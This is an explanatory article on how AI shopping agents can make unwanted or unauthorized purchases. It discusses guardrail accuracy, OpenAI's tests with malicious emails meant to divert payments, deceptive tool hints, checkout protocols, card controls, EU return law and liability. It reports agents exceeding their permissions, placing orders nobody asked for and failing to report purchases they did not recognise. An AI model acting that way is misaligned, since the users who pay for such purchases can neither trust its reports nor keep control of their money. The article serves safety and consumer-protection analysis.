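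OpenAI tested whether dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, adapted when their task or permissions changed partway through. According to OpenAI, dots passed in all 17 cases where the change explicitly concerned permission. This is a good result, but an agent that fails 16 percent of the time would still pass all 17 about one time in 20.

ChatGPT agent scored 99.9 percent on high-stakes messages, which, allowing for rounding, means that it failed at least once but in no more than about 0.15 percent of attempts. If the score is a plain share of attempts, there were at least 667. OpenAI may have run as many tests for financial transactions, but it didn't say so. Even if the agent had no failures in 667 of those tests, it could still make an unrequested purchase as often as once in about 220 attempts. For a household that places 100 orders a year, that would be roughly one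 every two years.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. Ten runs on each of 30 shops make 300 tests, but an agent that misreads a checkout will probably misread it every time, so the number of shops matters more than the number of runs.

In security tests of dots, OpenAI sent the agents 16,600 malicious emails over 100 runs to see whether they could induce unauthorized actions, such as diverting a payment. None succeeded. By the rule of three, the plausible success rate is up to 0.02 percent per email or 3 percent per run. These rates measure different things, and a reader who sees only "zero successes" can't tell which one applies.

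### How many needless questions does a small false-alarm rate cause?

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find and order a desk lamp. The agent makes 17 clicks to search, filter and compare lamps, then the seven harmless clicks of the lamp shop's checkout, and finally clicks "Place order". A guardrail wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless clicks. The average number of needless questions per purchase is:

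24 × 0.05 = 1.2

If the guardrail also catches every purchase, the user answers an average of 2.2 questions per lamp, of which 1.2 are needless. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one needless question is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. In practice, the errors probably cluster on pages with words such as "checkout", so some purchases would bring several needless questions and others none, but the average would still be 1.2.

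| False-alarm rate per harmless click | Needless questions per purchase | Share of all questions that are needless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 19% |
| 0.4% | 0.1 | 9% |

A shopping trip like this one has 24 harmless clicks for each purchase, so a guardrail would have to classify 99.6 percent of the harmless clicks correctly to ask only one needless question in ten purchases. This problem is harder to see in WebGuard, where more than a fifth of the actions are HIGH, compared with one click in 25 on this trip.

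Recall also doesn't measure the inattention that needless questions cause. If a user approves "Place order" without reading the total, recall is still 100 percent because the agent asked, but the user has lost much of the protection that asking provides.

OpenAI came closer to measuring both errors when it tested Auto-review, a second model that blocks actions it judges unsafe, for use with dots. It edited records of its employees' sessions so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission. It made 30 such cases for each of six categories, including financial commitments, and measured how many Auto-review blocked. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often Auto-review refused them. According to OpenAI, Auto-review was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action.

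Each category has only 30 cases, so each miss lowers recall by more than three points, and even a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of almost 10 percent. The refusals only roughly measure false alarms, because some of the 5,000 requests may have warranted refusal. To get a false-alarm rate for shopping, OpenAI would have to check the refusals by hand and report purchases separately.

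## Can the website or the payment network announce the charge instead?

A shop's developers know which request places an order, even when the button only reads "Continue". The shop could pass this information to agents on the page or through a separate interface for programs. The card system could also ask the buyer about a charge, regardless of how the agent interpreted the page.

### Tools that a page offers to agents

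WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer agents named tools, such as `add_to_cart`, alongside its buttons. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the browser runs the shop's code. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Google (2026) considers tools more reliable than clicking because the website declares what each one is for, so the agent has less to interpret.

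The lamp shop could offer click 7 as a tool:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "place_order",
  description: "Places the order and charges the buyer's card.",
  inputSchema: { type: "object", properties: {} },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: placeOrder
});
```

The `consequentialHint` marks an action as significant or hard to reverse. Google (2026) advises website developers to use it for booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user first. Another hint, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool that changes nothing.

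All hints default to false, according to specification.website's *WebMCP*, so an agent can infer little from a missing one. Google (2026) therefore separately advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. This assumption is safe, but it doesn't distinguish the purchase from other changes. Suppose the lamp shop had one tool for each of the eight clicks and marked only the read-only ones. Clicks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 change data on the server, so an agent that asked before every change would ask five times, four of them unnecessarily. If the shop also set `consequentialHint` on the purchase tool, the agent could ask only before the purchase.

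Experience with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) suggests that many shops would leave the hints out. According to a post on the MCP blog (2026), agents should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. But many servers ship without annotations, and the programs that connect to them vary in how strictly they apply this default.

A shop can also turn an existing form into a tool by adding a few attributes to its HTML. One of these, `toolautosubmit`, lets the agent submit the form. If the lamp shop left it off the order form, the agent could fill in the form through the tool and leave the buyer to submit it.

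### Who has adopted WebMCP

WebMCP is still experimental. The draft, *WebMCP*, comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has editors from Microsoft and Google, and states that it is not on the W3C's standards track. In June 2026, Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149 that websites can join to use the feature with real visitors. Microsoft offers a similar trial in Edge. Farolino, one of the draft's editors, reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supports the version in which scripts register the tools, but not the one based on forms. When Google announced its trial, the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, had taken no public position.

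The first large group of shops joined in August, when Shopify switched the tools on for every store built with Liquid, its template language, with nothing for shopkeepers to install. Agents can use the tools to search the catalogue, change the cart and open the checkout. The tool that opens the checkout, `proceed_to_checkout`, doesn't complete the purchase, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. On "eligible" checkouts, Shopify replaces the store's tools with a separate set. If the lamp shop ran on Shopify, the agent could use tools for clicks 1 and 2, but whether it had tools after that would depend on whether the checkout was eligible.

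Later the same month, OpenAI added support for such tools to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* describes an arrow in the address bar that shows whether a tool can read data or make changes. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm purchases. If the page has no suitable tool, it clicks and types instead. The feature required GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra and was not available in company or school workspaces.

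There is little sign that sites outside Shopify use the tools. Lumar's *WebMCP*, a reference page from a company that audits websites, cites a July survey that found the tools on almost no sites apart from demonstrations. Shopify's launch came after that survey.

### Wrong hints, false hints and ordinary buttons

A tool's name can be as ambiguous as a button's label. In a Microsoft presentation, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) imagines a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`. The user wants to see the final cart, so the agent calls the tool, which completes the purchase. Huang asks whether the agent should be accountable for the mistake or whether the site should have tested the name with different agents and in different languages. A correct `consequentialHint` would resolve the ambiguity before the call, but a developer who names a tool carelessly may also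 set the hint carelessly.

A dishonest shop could mark `place_order` as read-only. The documentation of agent-browser, a browser tool for AI agents, warns that a page can lie about a tool's effects, so agent-browser doesn't let the page's hints override the user's confirmation rules. Like the legal phrase on an order button, the hints are a better reason to stop than to proceed. A shop has little to gain by marking a harmless tool as consequential, so an agent can believe that hint and stop, but a `readOnlyHint` from an unknown shop deserves much less trust.

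In a message to a W3C mailing list, Jones (2025) proposed a separate layer that compares a tool's declared intent with its results. He feared that without it, an agent could order goods from Amazon with his card and leave him to pay for them. If the layer checked only results, it would detect a false declaration only after the first unwanted order, though it could still protect later buyers.

Accurate hints don't help if the agent uses the page's buttons. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) notes that WebMCP "doesn't prevent an agent from interacting with the site's other controls." Microsoft also tells sites to keep those controls so that the page works without an agent. An agent that has just read the description of `place_order` could still click "Place order" on the screen without triggering the check on the tool.

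Payment frames are another gap, because a frame from another website can't register tools unless the shop adds a permission to the frame's tag. Without that permission, an order button inside a payment provider's embedded form has no tool, even though it is the control that spends money.

### The browser's own payment window

A website can announce the amount through the browser's Payment Request interface, which the W3C made a full standard in 2022. The shop's script gives the browser the total and the accepted payment methods. The browser or a wallet such as Google Pay then opens its own window, where the buyer approves the payment. Chrome, Edge and Safari support the interface, but Firefox doesn't by default.

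For the lamp, the script would pass "48.00" and "EUR" in fixed fields, so the amount would be equally clear on a Bengali site and an English one. The wallet may also require a fingerprint or a passcode, which an agent normally can't supply.

The window still doesn't mark the commitment step exactly. Opening it doesn't spend money. Approval gives the shop the payment details, and the shop must then make the charge, which may happen at once or after one more review page. An agent that receives only a picture of the web page may not see the window, just as it may not see the operating system's menus. And if the buyer types a card number into an ordinary form, the shop's script never makes the request that opens the window.

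### Checkouts with an explicit last call

An agent can also skip the page and send its requests to the shop directly. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI, Stripe and Meta created, gives every participating shop the same calls. The lamp purchase needs about four:

| Call | What the shop does | Does it bind the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Create session | Starts a checkout with one lamp | No |
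| Update session | Saves the address and returns the delivery options and tax | No |
| Update session | Saves the free standard delivery and returns a total of 48 euros | No |
| Complete session | Processes the payment and creates the order | Yes |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires the shop to create an order on the last call, "complete", and return it in the response. A guardrail for this checkout only needs to hold every "complete" call until the user has approved the total. This rule doesn't depend on labels, languages or frames, and it would catch every charge with no false alarms as long as shops implement the calls correctly.

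The total has to be right too. If the user switched to express delivery for 12 euros and the shop failed to update the total, the user could approve 48 euros and pay 60. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* requires shops to demonstrate before launch that they recalculate the total after such a change. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the buyer triggers the last call in ChatGPT by clicking "Buy". Anyone can build on the protocol, but OpenAI limits this checkout to approved partners.

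The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) works in a similar way. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a Google project with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. The protocol's website now also lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Stripe among the companies developing it.

A UCP checkout has a status that the agent can read. According to Shopify, "incomplete" means that information is missing, "requires_escalation" means that the shop needs something from the buyer, and "ready_for_complete" means that the agent can finish the purchase. The last status describes the shop's data, not whether the user has given permission to buy. An agent asked only for the total with delivery would reach "ready_for_complete" by doing what the user wanted, and it should stop there.

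Google's *Native checkout* explains that the company's ordinary interface completes the purchase without the agent, so that this step runs the same way every time. But a second agent operating Google's page from the outside would have to read its buttons like any others. Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* shows that clicking "Buy now" there only creates a checkout session, so stopping at that label would be a false alarm.

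Some purchases start through a protocol but finish on an ordinary web page. When a UCP checkout needs the buyer to step in, the shop returns a link to its website. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a thread in Shopify's developer forum, a developer sent a valid request to complete a checkout and received all the items and totals back. But Shopify refused to finish the purchase because the checkout was "ineligible for completion via API", and directed the buyer to the store's page. If an agent follows that link in a browser, it still has to recognize "Place order" from the screen.

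### A signature for each purchase

ACP and UCP make the purchase easy to identify, but a faulty agent could still send the final call without asking the buyer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof that the buyer agreed. It works inside a commerce protocol such as UCP and uses mandates, digitally signed records that nobody can alter without detection. The first version had separate mandates for the buyer's conditions, the cart and the payment. The newer specification links a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the buyer is getting, to a Payment Mandate.

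The payments company Eco describes the steps for a buyer who is present. For the lamp, the agent would prepare mandates for one lamp at 48 euros and pass them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that ordinary software controls instead of a model. The user reads the mandates there and signs. The user's wallet provider checks the signature and releases a payment credential. Before starting the payment, the shop checks that the mandate matches the checkout it created.

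An agent that misread the situation couldn't spend the 48 euros this way, because it would have no signature. The protection now depends on the user reading the screen rather than on the model recognizing the purchase.

Users can also sign an open mandate in advance, for instance for a desk lamp at up to 50 euros, and let the agent buy while they are away. Nobody then looks at the final cart. AP2's specification lists as a threat a manipulated agent that uses one open mandate to approve several checkouts. If three shops each received an order for a 48-euro lamp, every order would be within the limit, but the total would be 144 euros. The rules forbid the agent to sign a second purchase before it has a receipt rejecting the first. The specification lets payment companies decide whether to refuse overlapping mandates as well.

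AP2 is not yet an industry standard, but its developers are handing the work to groups in the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The first version did not include bank transfers such as Pix, which were planned for later.

### Checks when the card is charged

Unlike the other methods, card checks work in shops that have done nothing to support agents, because any shop that takes a card payment has to request authorization from the issuer. A user can therefore give the agent its own card or token (a substitute card number), with a spending limit or a rule that each charge needs approval.

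Visa and Mastercard both announced tokens for agents in 2025, and American Express followed in April 2026 with a developer kit. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide that also covers other networks, explains that American Express cardholders use the Amex app to link a card to particular agents and review those agents' planned purchases. Stripe lets companies that issue cards through it set limits and use software to approve or decline each charge. The software has about two seconds to answer, which is too short for a person to respond. It would therefore have to decline any charge the user hadn't already approved, ask the user, and let the agent try again.

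Suppose the user asks only for the lamp's total, and the agent clicks "Place order" by mistake. The shop's server creates the order and requests 48 euros. The card program finds no approved purchase and declines, so the order fails and the user loses nothing. A simple 50-euro limit would cap the loss but let this charge through, because it checks only the amount, not whether the user wanted the lamp.

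The check also comes after the order is placed, and some shops keep the order even if the card fails. Amazon may try another payment method on the account, so declining the agent's card there could move the charge to the user's own card.

The card program sees only requests for that particular card, so it misses some commitments and sees others too late:

| What the agent accepts by mistake | What the agent's card program sees |
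|---|---|
| A lamp for 48 euros on the agent's card | 48 euros, just after the order |
| The same lamp on a card saved with the shop | Nothing |
| The same lamp by invoice or cash on delivery | Nothing |
| A made-to-order lamp with a 10-euro deposit | 10 euros now, and 38 euros before delivery |
| A hotel room with a fee for guests who don't turn up | Perhaps a card check now, and the fee months later |
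| A free trial that turns into a subscription | Perhaps a card check now, and the first payment when the trial ends |

Declining a late charge keeps the money in the account, but the user may still owe it. As with the bank's check, saving a card without buying anything can cause a false alarm.

How much these methods help depends on how many purchases they cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 purchases, 20 of them through a protocol that always asks the user before the last call. On the other 80, made on ordinary pages, it recognizes 90 percent of the commitment steps, so it places eight orders without asking. If six of these use the agent's card and every charge needs approval, the user can refuse those six payments, but all eight orders have already reached the shops.

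The eight orders placed without asking would fall to four if the agent's recall on ordinary pages rose from 90 to 95 percent. If recall stayed at 90 percent, the protocol would have to handle 60 of the 100 purchases instead of 20 to achieve the same reduction.

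## Does it matter whether the purchase can be undone?

If an agent orders a 48-euro lamp that nobody wanted, the user can usually return it and lose only the postage and some time, but a 48-euro concert ticket for the wrong night usually means losing the full price. An agent could ask for confirmation more readily the harder a purchase is to reverse. It might then order the lamp on its own but ask before buying the ticket.

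### Grading actions by how hard they are to reverse

When OpenAI wrote the rules for Operator, it considered how much harm each kind of task and action could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator refused to buy or sell stocks at all. But the rules cover whole categories, so the agent has to ask before buying shoes even if the shop accepts returns.

OpenAI also looked at how many of the model's mistakes were reversible. Before adding any safeguards, it gave the model 100 tasks like those it expected from users, including purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight of them were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe:

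- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a reminder to take medicine, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

Only the food order was a purchase, and a restaurant may start cooking within minutes. The medicine reminder involved no money but could have done more harm than a wrong meal. OpenAI didn't describe the eight easily reversed errors, so outsiders can't tell how many were purchases.

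Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when the user tries to reverse it. In their study of phone apps, Zhang and colleagues started with three categories: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. The experts in their workshops found this too simple. The final version has separate categories for actions with a deadline, such as retracting a message within two minutes, and for actions that become harder to reverse at each stage, such as an order, which the buyer can cancel before shipping but has to return afterwards.

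Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could set their own policies with these categories. A user might tell the agent to treat any action as minor if it is reversible in several steps before a deadline and doesn't affect other people. Under that policy, the agent could buy the lamp without asking.

For this to work, the agent has to categorize the purchase correctly, and even people often disagree about the category. Two trained annotators chose the same reversibility label for an action only 55.5 percent of the time, so a third annotator had to settle many cases. The models in the study, which date from 2024 or earlier, matched the final label in 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions.

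### What a buyer in the EU can get back

A consumer in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right of withdrawal comes from the same directive as the rule on order buttons. According to the model instructions in the version on EUR-Lex (2022), the 14 days for goods start when the buyer receives them. The buyer then has another 14 days to send them back. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal, but it can wait until the goods arrive or the buyer proves they were sent.

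The buyer can lose money even if the purchase can be undone. A shop may make the buyer pay the return postage, and it doesn't have to refund the extra cost of faster delivery. If the agent chose express delivery for the lamp, the buyer would get back 48 of the 60 euros.

Suppose return postage for the lamp costs 6 euros, and packing it and taking it to the post office takes the buyer half an hour, worth 10 euros. The buyer's loss then depends on when they notice the order.

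| When the buyer notices | How they can undo the purchase | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shop sends the lamp | Cancel the order | A few minutes |
| Within 14 days of delivery | Withdraw and return the lamp | 16 euros |
| Later | Only under the shop's own return policy, if it allows more time | Up to 48 euros |

The last figure is an upper limit because the buyer still has a lamp to use or sell.

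Buyers have no right to withdraw from some purchases. Article 16 of *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) excludes hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date, as well as goods that spoil quickly or are made to the customer's specifications. Buyers of train and plane tickets have no such right either. The order for the wrong meal in OpenAI's test would therefore have been final in the EU too, unless the restaurant agreed to a refund.

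Concert tickets fall under the exception for leisure services. Paylogic, a ticket platform, tells its customers in *Can I use the 14 day right of withdrawal* that the right doesn't cover festival or concert tickets for a specific date. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exception also covers tickets an agency sells in its own name on behalf of the organizer, as long as a cancellation would leave the organizer with the risk of an empty seat (BAILII, 2022). A computer-use agent therefore can't assume that a ticket is refundable just because the seller is an agency rather than the organizer.

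For downloads and streaming, the buyer can give up the right during checkout. The buyer loses it if the seller starts supplying the content with the buyer's express consent and the buyer has acknowledged losing the right. Shops often collect the consent and the acknowledgement with a tick box. An agent that ticks this box to activate the order button has made the purchase final, although ticking it doesn't spend any money.

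Under a separate rule, Article 22, a shop needs the consumer's express consent to any extra payment. If the shop instead relied on a default option that the consumer had to reject, the consumer can get that money back. This would probably cover a preselected warranty that an agent left in the cart, because the agent did nothing to choose it. If the agent had ticked the box itself, the shop could argue that the consumer had consented.

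### A button for undoing the order

Since June 19, 2026, shops selling online to EU consumers have had to offer a withdrawal function on their websites. *The EU's new withdrawal button*, an article by the British law firm Edwin Coe, explains that the requirement covers every online contract with a legal right of withdrawal, including those of British businesses that target the EU. According to an article on Mondaq, the consumer first clicks "withdraw from contract here", or an equally clear phrase, and then uses a "confirm withdrawal" function.

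The duty may not have taken effect everywhere on time. Shortly before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that Belgium had not yet written it into national law. In July, *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, described it as in force through local laws in all member states. A buyer whose shop has no button can still withdraw by email, because the button only adds to the existing methods.

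The withdrawal button makes it easier for an agent to correct its own mistake, because the agent can now look for two fairly standard labels, as it can with the order button, instead of searching for the right form. But the agent could also withdraw from a purchase that the user wanted to keep. "Confirm withdrawal" doesn't commit any money, so a guardrail that looks only for commitment steps would let the agent click it.

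US law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase, so they depend on the shop's cancellation window and return policy. Many shops accept returns, but they can exclude some products or charge a fee. An agent buying from an American shop therefore has to read the policy, whereas on an EU site it can often infer the buyer's minimum return rights from the type of product.

### Does the recourse survive if an agent clicked?

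The right of withdrawal should still apply when an agent makes the purchase, because the buyer doesn't have to give a reason or prove who clicked. If the agent's click counts as the user's, the user has a contract and can withdraw from it. Otherwise, there may be no contract, and the shop has no basis for keeping the money. The shop also can't exclude agents' purchases from this right in its terms, because under Article 25 a clause that restricts the directive's rights doesn't bind the consumer.

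Claims against the bank are harder because they often depend on whether the buyer authorized the payment. In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. It also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement with the error.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from bank accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 after that. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, they can lose any money that leaves the account later.

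Both regulations define "unauthorized" narrowly. Under Regulation Z, a charge is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the card or the login, unless the customer had told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

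Both definitions refer to a "person", so it is unclear how they apply to software. But if a bank treats an agent like a friend who borrowed the card, the user is in a weak position to dispute the charge. The journalist in the case of the dozen eggs had given Operator access to his grocery account, and he received the eggs. He could say he never gave permission to buy them, but the bank could answer that Operator appeared to have permission and that he got what he paid for.

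The American broadcaster KSL reports that Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others urge customers to be careful about the permissions they give AI shopping assistants. The banks say customers may have to pay if they authorized the assistant to buy and it misunderstood them. The personal finance publication Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, who calls this "the new refund trap". Painter has a commercial interest in the problem because he runs Nametag, a company that sells identity checks. Neither report cites a decided dispute about an agent's purchase.

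A chargeback, which reverses a card payment at the cardholder's request, has a similar weakness. Mastercard tells merchants that the standard chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to purchases by agents. The usual grounds are fraud, goods that never arrive and goods that don't match their description. If the agent misreads a "Place order" button and the shop sends a lamp that matches its description, none of these grounds clearly applies.

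Approving a payment in a banking app also makes it harder to dispute. A user who confirms a 48-euro charge out of habit will struggle to convince the bank that they didn't authorize it.

### Target's terms

The US retailer Target added rules on shopping agents to its terms in March 2026, before the launch of an assistant based on Google's Gemini. Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), customers may use only agents that both they and Target have approved. An agent's permissions can include placing orders and starting returns, and Target treats its purchases as "transactions authorized by you". Customers are responsible for reviewing the agent's actions and promptly reporting any that fall outside its permissions.

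A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that customers can return or exchange products bought through Gemini under the standard policy, Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. If the assistant ordered the wrong lamp, the customer would therefore be in about the same position as someone who had clicked on the wrong lamp themselves. Wilkins goes too far in concluding, in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*, that the customer will pay for any mistake.

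The terms are less clear about an agent that exceeds its permissions. One passage treats actions "within the scope of your approved permissions" as authorized, while another covers all purchases by an authorized agent without mentioning that limit. If a customer lets the agent fill the cart but not place orders, and it places one anyway, the customer could rely on the first passage and Target on the second. Target says it will consider the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorization and the applicable law.

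A general computer-use agent breaks Target's terms if it shops there without Target's approval. Target can cancel the agent's orders or close the customer's account, and customers accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by errors of registered AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* defines an error as a purchase that deviates from instructions the cardholder has confirmed. For the charge to be covered, the agent has to send these instructions to American Express, and the cardholder has to try to return the product first, where possible. The protection applies to American Express credit cards issued in the United States.

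Suppose a U.S. American Express cardholder confirms an instruction to buy a black desk lamp for up to $50, and the agent buys a white one for $48. The cardholder would try to return it, and American Express could cover what the shop didn't refund and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error. If the cardholder had asked for a "really nice" lamp, the company might refuse the claim because nobody can verify whether the lamp is really nice.

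American Express says it will provide protection against incorrect AI purchases "in the future", although Kiplinger writes that it is currently the only credit card provider offering it. In October 2026, the company published a framework for recording a cardholder's instructions, but the framework had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

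The cover also doesn't help when an agent tries to buy something for a user who only wanted a price. That user never confirmed an instruction to buy, so the agent has none to send to American Express. As with AP2's mandates, the purchase would then fail unless the agent used an ordinary card saved with the shop, and the cover wouldn't apply to that purchase.

Musat (2026) explains in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that American Express will protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent made the error, and will treat purchases by a compromised agent as fraud. The company told her that it isn't changing the underlying liability rules. Laurence Booth, head of the payments company Trust Payments, says in ABC Money that in Britain those rules largely assume a person makes and authorizes the purchase.

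### A rule for when to ask

A simple rule combines the chance of a mistake with its cost. The agent should ask if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the purchase is wrong or unwanted, L is the loss the user can't recover, and c is the cost of asking. The cost includes the seconds it takes to answer, any wait while the user is away, and a little of the attention that the user will need for the next question. Suppose p is 5 percent and c is 1 euro.

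| Purchase | Unrecoverable loss | Expected loss | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with free delivery | 16 euros | 0.80 euros | No |
| Lamp with express delivery for 12 euros | 28 euros | 1.40 euros | Yes |
| Lamp made to order | 48 euros | 2.40 euros | Yes |
| Non-refundable concert ticket | 48 euros | 2.40 euros | Yes |

A price limit would treat the ordinary lamp and the ticket alike, because both cost 48 euros. Price still matters, though. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. If half of such a fee were refundable and the chance of a mistake were only 1 percent, the expected loss would still be $150.

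Consumers also seem to care about price. In an American Express survey, 52 percent of Americans felt comfortable letting an agent buy cheap everyday items, but only 15 percent said the same of expensive ones such as electronics. The survey didn't distinguish refundable purchases from final ones.

The result is sensitive to p, the chance of a mistake. If asking costs 1 euro, the agent should ask about the ordinary lamp when p exceeds 6.25 percent (1 / 16) and about the ticket when p exceeds 2.1 percent (1 / 48). Suppose the 5 percent estimate came from a test with five mistakes in 100 purchases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would then be about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. At the low end, the agent shouldn't ask about either purchase, because the expected loss is below 1 euro even for the ticket (0.77 euros), while at the high end it should ask about both, because the expected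 loss is above 1 euro even for the lamp (1.81 euros).

The chance of a mistake also depends on the request. If the user sends a link to a particular lamp, the chance may be 1 percent. If they ask for "a nice lamp", it may be 20 percent, which raises the expected loss to 3.20 euros even though the lamp can be returned.

The rule assumes that asking prevents the mistake. OpenAI estimates that confirmations and similar measures removed about 90 percent of the risk from Operator's mistakes, though it doesn't explain how it measured this. If asking prevents 90 percent of mistakes, asking about the ticket still saves 2.16 euros on average. But if the user notices only 40 percent of mistakes when asked, the question saves 0.96 euros, which is too little to justify asking. In that case, the agent would do better to make the question clearer or ask fewer needless questions than to buy the ticket without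 asking.

### When the agent isn't sure that the click buys anything

The rule also applies when the agent doesn't know whether a button is the commitment step. If the user asked only for the total, any purchase would be a mistake, so the probability of a mistake is the probability that the click buys something. The table uses the probabilities from the invented "Continue" buttons.

| What the agent sees | Chance that the click buys | Returnable lamp | Non-refundable ticket |
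|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue" | 5% | 0.80 euros: click | 2.40 euros: ask |
| "Continue" and a final total | 17% | 2.72 euros: ask | 8.16 euros: ask |
| "Continue", a final total and a "Review" step still to come | 0.8% | 0.13 euros: click | 0.38 euros: click |

The agent can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about what a button does if the purchase can be returned. A guardrail with 90 percent recall might be acceptable for a lamp shop but not for a ticket office. In the second row, the agent can report the final total to the user without clicking or asking, because the total is already on the screen.

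### Refund terms are rarely next to the button

The main practical objection is that the agent often doesn't know L. The last page of a checkout shows the total, but the return policy is usually on another page. Even the return rights guaranteed by law depend on facts the page may not state clearly, such as whether the seller is a business or a private person and whether the goods are made to order.

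The agent can look up the return policy before it reaches the checkout, when a wrong click costs little. It can also recognize many final purchases by their type, because a ticket with a date on it or a hot meal is rarely refundable. If it still isn't sure, it can include its doubt in the calculation. Let r be the probability that the lamp is returnable. The expected loss is then:

0.05 × (16r + 48(1 − r))

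This is less than 1 euro only if r is above 87.5 percent, so an agent that is 80 percent sure it can return the lamp should ask. For an unknown shop with no visible return policy, it is safest to assume the purchase is final.

A fraudulent shop can also copy a generous return policy and then refuse refunds, so the agent should rely on the policy only if it has some reason to trust the seller.

### A refund depends on noticing the mistake

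The user can return the lamp only if they notice the order in time. If they notice four out of five unwanted orders before the return deadline, the same formula gives an expected loss for the lamp of 0.05 × (0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 48), or 1.12 euros, so the agent should ask.

An agent can report every purchase as soon as it makes it. A message such as "I ordered the lamp for 48 euros, and you can return it until the 30th" interrupts the user less than a question, because the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer. If the user reads it before the shop sends the lamp, they may be able to cancel for free.

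But an agent can't report a purchase it didn't recognize. If it mistook "Place order" for a link to another page, it will tell the user that the total is 48 euros without mentioning an order. The same mistake keeps it from asking the user before the purchase and from reporting it afterward, so the user gets no report when they need it most. The program could check independently, for instance by looking for an order number on the page that follows each click.

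Starting a subscription without asking the user is riskier than ordering a physical product, even if both have a 14-day right of withdrawal. For a physical product, the 14 days start when the parcel arrives, so the user can notice the purchase in time to withdraw. For a service, they start when the contract forms, and no parcel arrives to alert the user. If an agent accidentally starts a subscription with a free month, the user may first notice it when the card is charged, after the deadline has passed.

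### Many small mistakes add up

A household that places 100 returnable orders a year with a 5 percent error rate gets five wrong parcels. At 16 euros each, these cost 80 euros, which includes the value of the two and a half hours spent packing and going to the post office. Asking about every order would cost 100 euros. The rule saves only 20 euros a year on average, and some people would pay that to avoid five returns.

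The comparison changes if the agent collects two lamp orders and asks about both at once. The expected loss without asking is then 1.60 euros, while the question still costs about 1 euro, so the agent should ask. Over the year, the household would answer 50 questions instead of 100. Combining orders works for purchases that can wait until the evening, but not for tickets to a concert that is about to sell out.

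An agent can also repeat a mistake. If it wrongly concludes that an order failed, it may place the order again, and each new order would pass the rule because the lamp is returnable. After ten attempts, the user would have 480 euros tied up until the refunds arrive and would have lost up to 160 euros. The chance that a second identical order is a mistake is far higher than 5 percent, so the program should ask before repeating a purchase, even if the item is easy to return.

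The rule also counts only the user's loss. When the French buyer returns the lamp, the shop refunds the price, loses what it paid for delivery, and may have to sell the lamp as used. If many users let agents buy freely because returns cost the users little, shops have a reason to shorten their return periods, charge fees or ban the agents.
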